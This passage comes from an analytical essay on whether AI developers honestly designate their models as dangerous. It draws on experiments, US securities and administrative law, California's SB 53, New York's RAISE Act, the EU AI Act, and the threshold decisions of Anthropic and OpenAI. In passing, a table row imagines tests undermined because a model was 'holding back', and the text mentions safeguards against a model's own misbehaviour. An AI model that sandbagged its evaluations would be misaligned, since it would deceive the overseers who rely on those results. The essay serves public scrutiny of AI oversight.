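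The same arithmetic applies to a developer. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as adding safeguards to a harmless one, the developer should designate any model with more than a 10 per cent chance of meeting the threshold. Suppose a launch is close, and delaying it would make unnecessary safeguards twice as bad. The cut-off rises to 2 ÷ 11, or about 18 per cent, so the developer would no longer designate a model with a 15 per cent chance. Nobody has changed their mind about the model or said anything false. A sincerity norm would not reveal the change unless the developer had to state the probability or the cut-off it used.

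The consequences of a verdict can change what people believe as well as how much proof they require. An executive who wants to launch a model may come to think that a 15 per cent chance is really 5 per cent. Counting verdicts can't distinguish a changed belief from a higher standard of proof, because both lead to fewer convictions.

Mock jurors also lose nothing when they convict, whereas a developer that designates its own model as dangerous bears much of the resulting loss. Freedman's null results are therefore no reassurance about developers, and Kerr's positive result can't show how strong the temptation would be for them.

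### Promising to be honest

Leaders might resist the temptation if they had to promise honesty before making their finding. For some years, the best-known evidence for a simple fix of this kind was *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino and colleagues. It reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. In its field experiment, car insurance customers who signed at the top appeared to report about 10 per cent more miles driven, which could raise their premiums.

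*Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*, published in 2020 by the original researchers and two colleagues, reported several failed attempts to reproduce the finding, including a direct replication with more than 1,200 people. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

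The failure concerned where people sign, and it left open whether a promise of honesty works better than no promise. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested this in *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (2025). In their experiment, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money in a game and reported their income for tax, and they could keep more by reporting less. Some took no oath, and the rest took one of 21 oaths that researchers had proposed and selected.

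Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased honest reporting, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved tax evasion. The other 11 had no clear effect. Experts predicted the results better than laypeople, but neither group identified the most effective oaths. A company that wrote its own oath would therefore have little assurance that it was effective.

The players knew exactly what they had earned, so anyone who reported less knew that the report was false. An oath might similarly discourage an executive from signing "the tests found nothing" after reading that they had found something. It is less likely to help when the results are ambiguous and she has persuaded herself that they are reassuring, because she can keep her oath and still be wrong. The players also acted alone and for small sums, while a designation may pass through an advisory group and a chief executive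 who each rely on someone else's summary.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The experiment that most resembles the designation problem took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported that a plant was over the limit risked losing a client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, reports a two-year study of this arrangement.

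Under the usual system, the auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limit. Soon afterwards, the researchers had the same chimneys measured by independent teams, whose readings were spread out on both sides of the limit. For particulates (soot and dust), the auditors reported that about 7 per cent of plants were over the limit, when the true figure was about 59 per cent.

The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups, one of which kept the old system. In the other, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and independent teams rechecked a sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. They were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limit. Their plants cut pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably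 because the operators expected the regulator to see the true figures.

A pollution reading is a plain assertion, so every norm in the philosophical debate already applied to the auditors. They had measuring equipment, a legal duty to report and a clear numerical limit, and many still reported false figures. Showing that a sincerity norm applies to designations would therefore not be enough to make them honest. The auditors became much more truthful after the researchers changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work.

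The experiment can't show which of those changes mattered most, because the plants in the reformed group got all of them at once. Random assignment might have done little if nobody had rechecked the readings, or the rechecks might have worked almost as well under the old payment system.

A developer that evaluates its own model has an even more direct conflict of interest than the auditors did, since it fills the roles of both plant and auditor. The bunching in Gujarat is therefore a reasonable warning, but not an estimate of how often developers misreport. AI companies have reputations to protect and employees who may object or leave, and some have published findings against their own interests.

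Misreporting would also be harder to detect. The researchers in Gujarat found it by comparing hundreds of readings with a second measurement of the same thing. A developer makes only a few threshold decisions a year, and OpenAI's do not depend on a single number, so misreporting would not show up as a cluster of results just below a limit. A second team could repeat the tests only if the developer gave it the same version of the model and the same tools. Even then, the two teams might honestly disagree about what the results meant, which is much less likely with a pollution reading from a chimney.

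## What courts and statutes demand of official findings and company statements

The pollution auditors in Gujarat already had a legal duty to report honestly, and many of them ignored it. A duty does little without enforcement, but lawmakers and judges first have to decide whether it requires speakers to believe what they say, have evidence for it, or be right. Philosophers can leave that question open, but judges have to settle it to rule on whether a company owes money or a government decision stands. American securities law covers companies that say "we believe". Administrative law covers officials who have the power to make a decision but give a false reason for it. More recently, California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that apply to AI developers directly.

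### Three ways to mislead with "we believe"

In December 2005 Omnicare, the largest American provider of pharmacy services to nursing homes, sold 12.8 million shares to the public. Its filings said "we believe" that its contracts and pharmacy practices complied with federal and state law. According to SCOTUSblog's *An opinion on opinions* (2015), investors alleged that Johnson & Johnson was paying kickbacks so that Omnicare's agents would persuade doctors to prescribe its drug Risperdal to residents. Omnicare settled with government agencies for almost $200 million without admitting guilt.

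The investors sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. That section makes a company liable if the document registering its shares contains an untrue statement of material fact, or omits a material fact that readers need in order not to be misled. Omnicare argued that it could be liable for an opinion only if it did not genuinely hold that opinion, which is in effect a sincerity norm. The investors argued that a false opinion was enough for liability, which is in effect a truth norm.

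In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that a sincere statement of pure opinion is not an untrue statement of fact, "regardless whether an investor can ultimately prove the belief wrong" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2015). But the Court also held that a sincere opinion can mislead people about the grounds for it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, has since written in a ruling published by FindLaw that an opinion can make a company liable only if the speaker did not hold it, the facts given in support were untrue, or the speaker misled a reasonable investor by leaving out information.

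If a developer announces, "We believe the model is below the threshold," but its leaders think the model is above it, they have misstated a fact about themselves, because "we believe" asserts that they hold the belief. Kagan made an exception for insincere statements of belief that turn out to be correct. If a chief executive says she believes her company's televisions have the sharpest picture on the market, but thinks they don't, Section 11 does not make the company liable if they actually do. Securities law compensates people for losses, and nobody loses money by relying on a true claim. A safety regulator has more reason to object, since an executive who was willing to lie about this model may well lie about the next one.

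The leaders may instead be sincere but support their opinion with a false factual claim. Kagan's example was a chief executive who believes the company's televisions have the sharpest picture "because" they use a patented technology that competitors lack. If competitors have the technology too, the company has misstated a fact, whatever the executive believes about the picture. A developer would do the same if it wrote, "We believe the model is below the threshold because it failed every attempt to break into a hardened system", when the model had succeeded in three of its forty attempts. The leaders might honestly think three successes are too few to matter, but they would still have to report them correctly.

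The opinion may also be sincere and contain no false fact, yet omit something important about its basis. Kagan imagined a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or while knowing that the federal government disagrees. In a passage quoted by the law firm Proskauer, she wrote that investors expect the opinion not only to be sincere but also to "fairly align[] with the information in the issuer's possession". A developer would not meet this expectation if it said it believed a model was below the threshold but didn't mention that it had not run the relevant tests, or that its own advisory group had concluded the opposite.

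This part of the ruling covers leaders who honestly believe something on very thin evidence, a case that a sincerity norm misses. It also gives a chief executive less incentive to leave the advisory group's report unread.

Kagan did not require companies to disclose every doubt. A company that believes its conduct is lawful need not reveal that one junior lawyer disagreed if six senior colleagues approved it. The Second Circuit applied the same idea in *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016). A drug company had expressed optimism about winning approval for a new medicine without telling investors that American regulators had told it they preferred double-blind studies, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. Proskauer reports that the court found the regulators' feedback did not conflict with any reasonable reading of the company's statements. By the same reasoning, a developer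 could probably say that it believed a model was below the threshold without mentioning that an outside evaluator would have preferred a harder test. Its silence would be much harder to defend if the evaluator had said that the test could not detect the capability at all.

*Omnicare* also does not require a company to investigate. SCOTUSblog notes that the Court focused mostly on what reasonable investors would believe, and less on whether the speaker had looked into the matter properly. A company can therefore meet the standard by admitting how weak its grounds are. "We believe the model is below the threshold, but we have not tested it for this" would be candid and satisfy *Omnicare* if it were true, although people living near a hospital that the model could shut down would rather the company ran the test.

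### Silence and half-truths

The third way of misleading still requires the company to have said something. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case, investors sued a company over something it had not said. Macquarie owned a business that stored bulk liquids, including a heavy fuel oil that typically contains about 3 per cent sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5 per cent by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were contracting for less storage, partly because the market for the heavy oil had declined, and its share price fell 41 per cent.

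A regulation called Item 303 requires companies to disclose known trends reasonably likely to materially affect their income. The investors said that Macquarie had broken it, and that this was fraud under a different regulation, Rule 10b-5(b). That rule bans untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to make "the statements made" not misleading.

The justices ruled unanimously that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling his parents only that he had dessert is a half-truth, while telling them nothing is a pure omission. The investors could rely on the rule only if they could point to a statement that Macquarie's silence had made misleading.

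The Court thus drew the same line in law that Klieber drew in philosophy. A developer tells a half-truth if it reports only that its model has reached High when it knows the model has reached Critical, but not if it publishes nothing about the model.

Complete silence is rare because large companies publish a great deal. When the case went back to the appeals court, the Second Circuit noted in *City of Riviera Beach Gen. Emps. Ret. Sys. v. MacQuarie* that the investors had also complained of half-truths about the storage business. An AI developer with a newsroom, a safety framework and a report on each release gives critics many statements to compare with what it left out. The public knows least, and the developer is legally safest, when the developer says nothing about a model that outsiders have never heard of.

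The U.S. Supreme Court defined a pure omission as saying nothing "in circumstances that do not give any special significance to that silence". This appears to leave room for silence that does have meaning. If a developer promised to announce within thirty days whether each new model was Critical, readers could reasonably draw a conclusion from its silence on the thirty-first day. But in the same case the Court rejected a similar argument from the investors and the federal government, who said that people know companies must disclose the trends covered by Item 303 and so take silence to mean there are none. The Court answered that accepting this argument would remove the words "statements made" from the rule and turn a ban on fraud into a general duty of disclosure.

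American law contains duties to disclose, but legislators and regulators have to write them. Section 11, the provision at issue in *Omnicare*, also makes a company liable for omitting a material fact that it was "required" to state. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still enforce Item 303, even though private investors cannot use Rule 10b-5(b) to do so. Anyone who wants to stop developers from withholding designations should likewise write a separate duty to disclose.

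### A lawful decision with a contrived reason

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned a decision, whereas companies that sell shares mostly make assertions. The Census Act lets the Secretary of Commerce take the census "in such form and content as he may determine". In March 2018 the Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States, cities and campaign groups sued, fearing that households with noncitizens would not respond.

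Chief Justice John Roberts first found that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had the power to add a citizenship question to the census and enough evidence to justify it. The Census Bureau's experts had advised Ross to rely on existing government records instead. They predicted the question would cut the response rate among noncitizen households by 5.1 per cent. Ross replied that records alone would leave the bureau estimating the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if it also asked the question. Roberts thought the evidence allowed either choice and the law let the Secretary, not the bureau, decide.

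OpenAI's framework divides authority similarly, because its leadership can overrule the advisory group. On Roberts's reasoning, leaders act properly in overruling the group if they consider its evidence and explain why they read it differently.

Ross's explanation also failed because it did not match how the request came about. He began trying to add the question about a week after taking office, and no record from that time mentions voting rights. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question but thought it was his job to "find the best rationale". The director approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office at the Department of Justice. Neither enforces the Voting Rights Act, and neither made the request. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General himself. Their letter drew heavily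 on work by Ross's staff, and after sending it they declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

Roberts concluded that the voting rights explanation "seems to have been contrived", and added that judges were "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". The Court sent the decision back to Ross's department because the only reason he gave was not his real one. It did not hold that adding the question was unlawful, since Ross had the authority and adequate evidence to do so.

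Ross's case is the reverse of the sincere executive with thin evidence, and together they show that a rule about evidence and a rule about sincerity can't replace each other. The census case also weakens the puzzle's suggestion that someone who acts by authority has nothing to be insincere about. A decision to put a question on a form expresses no belief about voting rights, but Ross had to explain the decision, and his explanation could be false. Judges routinely require such explanations from agencies because they cannot review a decision without knowing its basis. This requirement creates an obligation to give reasons, which speech-act theory could not supply.

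The rule against contrived reasons is lenient. Roberts accepted that officials take office with policies in mind, look for support from other agencies, and have political motives they don't mention. A court may not reject a stated reason merely because there were also unstated ones. A developer that restricted a model partly because it was dangerous and partly because computing power was short would pass this test if it announced only the danger, but would fail if the danger had played no part.

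Roberts also explained why judges could review Ross's decision. He contrasted the Census Act, which limits the Secretary in several ways and requires an accurate count, with a statute that let the Director of Central Intelligence dismiss employees whenever he "deem[ed]" it advisable. That statute gave courts almost no standard for reviewing a dismissal. Hart drew the same contrast between a game with a scoring rule and a game of scorer's discretion. A safety policy that labeled a model Critical whenever the chief executive saw fit would resemble the intelligence statute. OpenAI's policy is closer to the Census Act because it defines Critical by what a model can do.

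Justice Clarence Thomas dissented from the ruling on Ross's reasons. He wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision because its stated reason was a pretext, and that opponents of any policy can easily accuse officials of deceit. He thought a court could properly find a pretext only if the stated reason had not affected the decision at all, and that the record would almost never prove this. He thought the evidence in this case suggested only that Ross had additional reasons he hadn't mentioned.

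Thomas was probably right that such proof is rare. The challengers won because the government agreed to hand over more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, after Ross filed a second memo that did not match his first account. Few people outside an AI company will see comparable documents about a capability designation. Unless outsiders can obtain internal records, a rule against pretexts would mostly catch developers whose employees leaked them.

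Ross was free to try again to add the citizenship question with a better explanation, but SCOTUSblog reported that the government had told the justices it had to finalise the census form within days. The government gave up two weeks after the ruling, and the 2020 census did not ask about citizenship.

### Openly declining to decide

Six years earlier, another part of the American government avoided giving a false reason by refusing to make a finding. On July 3, 2013, Egypt's army removed Mohamed Morsi, the country's elected president. The annual American spending law bars most aid to a government after a military coup removes an elected leader. Egypt was receiving about $1.3 billion a year in military aid, which the Obama administration did not want to cut off.

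Announcing that there had been no coup would have been close to an outright lie. Later that month, the State Department instead said that the law did not require it to make a formal determination and that making one was not in the national interest. One official told reporters that the government would not say whether it was a coup.

The administration deceived nobody about what it was doing, so there is little to object to under a sincerity norm. Its critics complained that it was evading the law, and they had a good argument based on the wording of the ban. The ban applied when the military had removed an elected leader, whether or not an official had said so. The administration acted as though the ban applied only once it made a finding, and then declined to make one. The wording of OpenAI's framework could lead to the same dispute.

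Congress could have ended the aid itself, but on July 31 the Senate voted 86 to 13 against Senator Rand Paul's proposal to do so. In October the administration withheld some fighter jets, tanks and other equipment, along with $260 million in cash, but still did not use the word "coup". A developer might likewise add safeguards to a model without designating it dangerous. That would reduce the danger, but outsiders would have no official finding to help them check whether the safeguards were strong enough.

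The spending law also set no deadline, so even an official who would eventually admit the facts could gain a good deal by delaying. After soldiers overthrew the president of Niger in July 2023, the United States did not formally conclude that a coup had taken place until October.

### California's rule for AI developers

California was the first American state to regulate what the largest AI companies say about catastrophic risk. Its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

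A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make one about whether it is implementing or complying with its own safety framework. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances".

A California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 lists the exception among the last amendments to the bill. Without it, a developer could have broken the law by publishing a careful finding that turned out to be wrong, so the legislators replaced something like a truth norm with a rule about belief and evidence. That rule is close to the judgments of most participants in Kneer's experiments, who accepted false claims from speakers with good grounds and rejected claims based on a hunch.

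The important word in the exception is "and". Suppose a developer incorrectly announces that its model does not meet the Critical threshold.

| What lay behind the false announcement | Good faith? | Reasonable? | Does the exception protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders believed it after thorough tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaders believed it after one weak test | Yes | No | No |
| Tests seemed to support it, but leaders had learned that the model was holding back | No | No | No |
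| Tests supported it, and leaders privately thought them wrong but said nothing | Doubtful | Perhaps | Probably not |

The second row shows the need for a reasonableness requirement, and the last row shows the need for good faith. The last row is the hardest to judge because SB 53 does not define "good faith". If good faith required personal belief, an executive who, like Lackey's juror Raymond, followed the evidence against a feeling she distrusted would fail the requirement. Courts usually take good faith to mean honesty of purpose, so an executive who set aside a private hunch because she thought the evidence outweighed it would probably meet it. An executive who had a specific reason to distrust the tests and kept it to herself probably would not.

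The ban on misleading statements also covers wording that is literally true. A developer that is convinced its model is dangerous but announces only that it "cannot rule out" the danger has misled the public and can hardly plead good faith. A company that exaggerated its model's powers for publicity would also be making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

The ban has a gap around hacking. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways. Expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons counts no matter who uses the model, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that makes skilled human hackers much faster,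 as many at OpenAI's High level might, could fall outside the definition. A large developer that lied about such a model would still break the law if the lie concerned its compliance with its own framework, but a smaller developer might not.

### What SB 53 does about silence

SB 53 requires some disclosures as well as banning false ones. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that left a Critical finding out of these summaries would violate a duty to disclose, the kind of rule that the investors in *Macquarie* lacked.

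For an unreleased model, the developer must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office keeps these summaries confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. State officials might therefore learn that a company was already using its most dangerous model internally while the public was told nothing. In its August announcement about Astra, OpenAI publicly disclosed information that SB 53 would have allowed it to give only to the state.

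The duty is to summarise "any assessment", so a developer that has made no assessments could avoid it. SB 53 prevents this by requiring a large developer to publish its own framework, describe in it how it assesses risks from internal use, and comply with it. This turns many of the promises in a safety policy into legal obligations. A company that promised tests and skipped them would be breaking the law, even if it said nothing false about the results.

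The developer still writes the promises and may change them. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could therefore raise its Critical threshold, decline to designate a model the next day, and publish the change and its justification almost a month later. But a contrived justification would arguably be a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

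Companies sometimes have good reason to keep details secret, since a full account of what a model can do may help someone misuse or steal it. SB 53 allows them to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing, and investigators can later check whether the stated reason was true.

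### Who enforces it

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to recover. The late amendments that added the good-faith exception also cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and it is a far smaller share for the leading developers. If delaying a launch would cost a company more than $1 million a day, the penalty alone will not give it enough reason to be honest, although a public lawsuit might, by damaging its reputation.

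Outsiders can complain to the attorney general, as the watchdog group The Midas Project did over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, but they cannot bring the case themselves. Enforcement therefore depends largely on the attorney general's office, which would need expert help to judge whether a reading of the test results was reasonable.

Employees may be the more promising source of evidence. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a note from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the law lets employees report a large developer to the authorities for making materially false or misleading statements about its framework, or for failing to follow it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks. An evaluator who wrote "above the threshold" in a report, and then read a public statement that the model was below it, could supply the kind of internal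 record that discredited Ross's explanation. But the late amendments removed contractors from these protections, which is unfortunate because outside specialists do some of the most thorough tests.

### New York and the European Union

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in their safety documents. Under such a rule, leaders who had avoided learning the truth could say they didn't know. California's rule is stricter on this point, because deliberate ignorance is seldom reasonable.

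Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and the amended act largely follows California's text. It gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

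The European Union leaves developers less control over the designation. Its AI Act has a category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose developers must test them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in the category if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A developer that disagrees must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

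These rules address several of the problems that make a withheld designation hard to criticise. They set a deadline of two weeks, and the trigger is an amount of computing, which a developer can measure without judging whether the model is dangerous. A developer that says nothing breaks the law, and the Commission can designate the model anyway. A party that wants to escape the rule must produce the evidence, as with the presumption of drug trafficking that Ho discusses.

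This designation is clear but conveys little. Many models exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the label does not indicate whether a particular one can break into a hospital's network. The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, adds capability thresholds. Developers may sign it as a way to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories define risk tiers for their models, at least partly by capability, and allow a safety margin for what their tests might miss. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, which must justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

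The last requirement is a useful test of both sincerity and evidence. Leaders who really believe that a model is safe because it fails without expert help can easily write that they would change their minds if it succeeded alone. This is harder for leaders who decided first and looked for a rationale afterwards, and what they write will bind them later.

| | California | New York | European Union |
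|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties on new models since August 2, 2025; Commission can fine developers since August 2, 2026 |
| Who decides that a model is dangerous | Developer, under its own framework | Developer, under its own framework | Commission for "systemic risk"; developer for capability tiers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

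The Commission can fine developers that "intentionally or negligently" break the rules or give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer that makes an honest mistake can therefore be fined only if it was careless. California's law sets almost the same standard in a different way, though a European fine could be many times larger.

### Investors, officials and AI companies

Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares, and their interests may differ from everyone else's. Investors in Omnicare lost money when the truth emerged. Investors in an AI company might gain when they learn that its model can do something dangerous, because a model that can break into hardened systems can probably do a lot of valuable work as well. A developer could therefore hide a capability without harming its shareholders, while greatly harming hospitals that would have strengthened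 their defences. The hospitals could not sue under the rules in *Omnicare* and *Macquarie* because they bought no shares. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by banning "materially" false statements to anyone, but it does not specify to whom the matter must be important.

Readers also expect more care from some documents than from others. *Omnicare* concerned a registration statement, which lawyers and accountants check line by line, and according to SCOTUSblog, investors give an opinion in such a statement more weight than one in a blog post. OpenAI designated Astra in a post on its website. The company could argue that readers should not expect the same care from a post, but this would be a poor excuse when the post announces an official decision under its safety policy and outsiders have nothing more formal to rely on.

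Ross had to give an honest reason because Congress had delegated a public power to him, and courts make sure that officials use such powers as Congress intended. A company, by contrast, is ordinarily free to make decisions about its own product for bad reasons or for none. The argument for holding a developer to an official's standard is that its designation of a model may determine what protection the public gets from a risk the public did not choose. Governments have only begun to accept that argument, and none of these laws requires a developer to explain each threshold decision to the public at the time.

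Copying the courts' remedy would also be a mistake. When judges find that an agency's reason was contrived, they usually set the decision aside and let the agency start again. If a developer put its strictest safeguards on a model to save computing power but claimed to be worried about hacking, cancelling the designation would make nobody safer. The developer should have to correct the explanation and keep the safeguards until it has made a proper finding. If a developer gives a contrived reason for *not* designating a model, that decision should be set aside, because keeping it in place while the developer reconsiders would leave the model without the safeguards it may need.

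## The record of designations since May 2025

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published reasons for several of their threshold decisions, though they had no legal duty to do so. In most of these decisions, the developer announced that it would treat a model as dangerous without claiming to have found that it was. OpenAI's decision on Astra is the clearest exception.

### Claude Opus 4

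When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed ASL-3. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 but wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required it.

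As safeguards, Anthropic added classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers and paid outsiders to look for ways around them. It protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with more than 100 security controls. It also limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the whole model.

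Anthropic called all this "precautionary and provisional". A passage in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses confusion about how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The difference hardly mattered under Anthropic's policy, which provided for precautionary designations. Anthropic (2024) had promised that if it could not show a model to be sufficiently far below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" that threshold.

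It is less clear whether Anthropic had a choice. The company wrote that it had acted "proactively" and that its policy let it apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. But if it had tried and failed to show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, the policy required ASL-3. "Not yet determined" could mean either that the tests were unfinished or that they were finished but inconclusive. The model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, described a trial in which participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as a control group did without it. That result is hard to reconcile with the model being safely below the threshold.

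Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. By February 2026, it was planning to keep or improve them for models with this level of weapons capability.

### ChatGPT agent and the biology threshold

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote of biology and chemistry, "We have decided to treat this launch as High capability". The company defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) could not say for sure that the model had this ability, but thought that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards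 included refusals, automatic flagging of suspicious requests and expert review.

The evidence was mixed enough to justify that wording. The model beat the average human score on a test of virology troubleshooting, but so did every other model OpenAI tested, including the much older GPT-4o. It fell short of the expert baselines on two tests of laboratory knowledge. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven biosecurity specialists rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They also thought that an inexperienced user would still need practical laboratory skills, and that the model's mistakes could delay even a semi-experienced user by months.

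Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, pointed out in *ChatGPT Agent* that on OpenAI's tests the system performed much like o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. OpenAI answered that its recent models had already been "on the cusp", and that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold. This is sensible, because a developer that waited for one dramatic jump might never designate anything. It also means that OpenAI chose exactly when to make the designation, which it acknowledged by using the verb "decided".

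OpenAI used nearly the same sentences for GPT-5's reasoning model the following month. Repeating a formula is not dishonest if it remains true, but readers learn less from it each time, since they can't tell whether the evidence has become stronger. More than a year later, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it had "determined" that Astra reaches High in biology, but elsewhere in the card that it was "treating" Astra as High as a precaution. It added that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. Only "determined" implies a finding, and the reservation about laboratory studies suggests that "treating" is the accurate word.

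### GPT-5.3-Codex and the complaint in California

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, "does not reach High capability on cybersecurity", though it expected later models to do so soon. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* reports the same finding for the next programming model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on February 5, 2026, announced that the company was treating the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI explained its reasoning more fully than it had for biology. It had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering serious flaws, automating an attack from beginning to end, and operating consistently enough to do damage at scale or escape notice. The company chose a test for each skill. A model had to pass all three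 tests to count as High, but passing them did not prove that it was High, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. On the consistency test, it scored 90 per cent over 34 challenges and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 per cent, a difference of about one challenge. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in another test. A developer with these results could honestly write that it couldn't rule out High, and OpenAI published the results that counted against a High designation.

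OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful. He wrote on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). Altman was probably using shorthand, but he asserted what the company had written that it could not establish. Someone who read only his post would have thought that OpenAI had established it.

Because of the designation, OpenAI introduced monitoring and required identity checks for people who often made risky requests. It also automatically rerouted suspicious traffic to a weaker model, as its *Cyber Safety* explains. A month later, OpenAI applied safeguards for High cyber capability to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

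OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without a safeguard against the model's own misbehaviour. The Midas Project complained under SB 53 that OpenAI's framework requires this protection at High. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. OpenAI said the framework requires the protection only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

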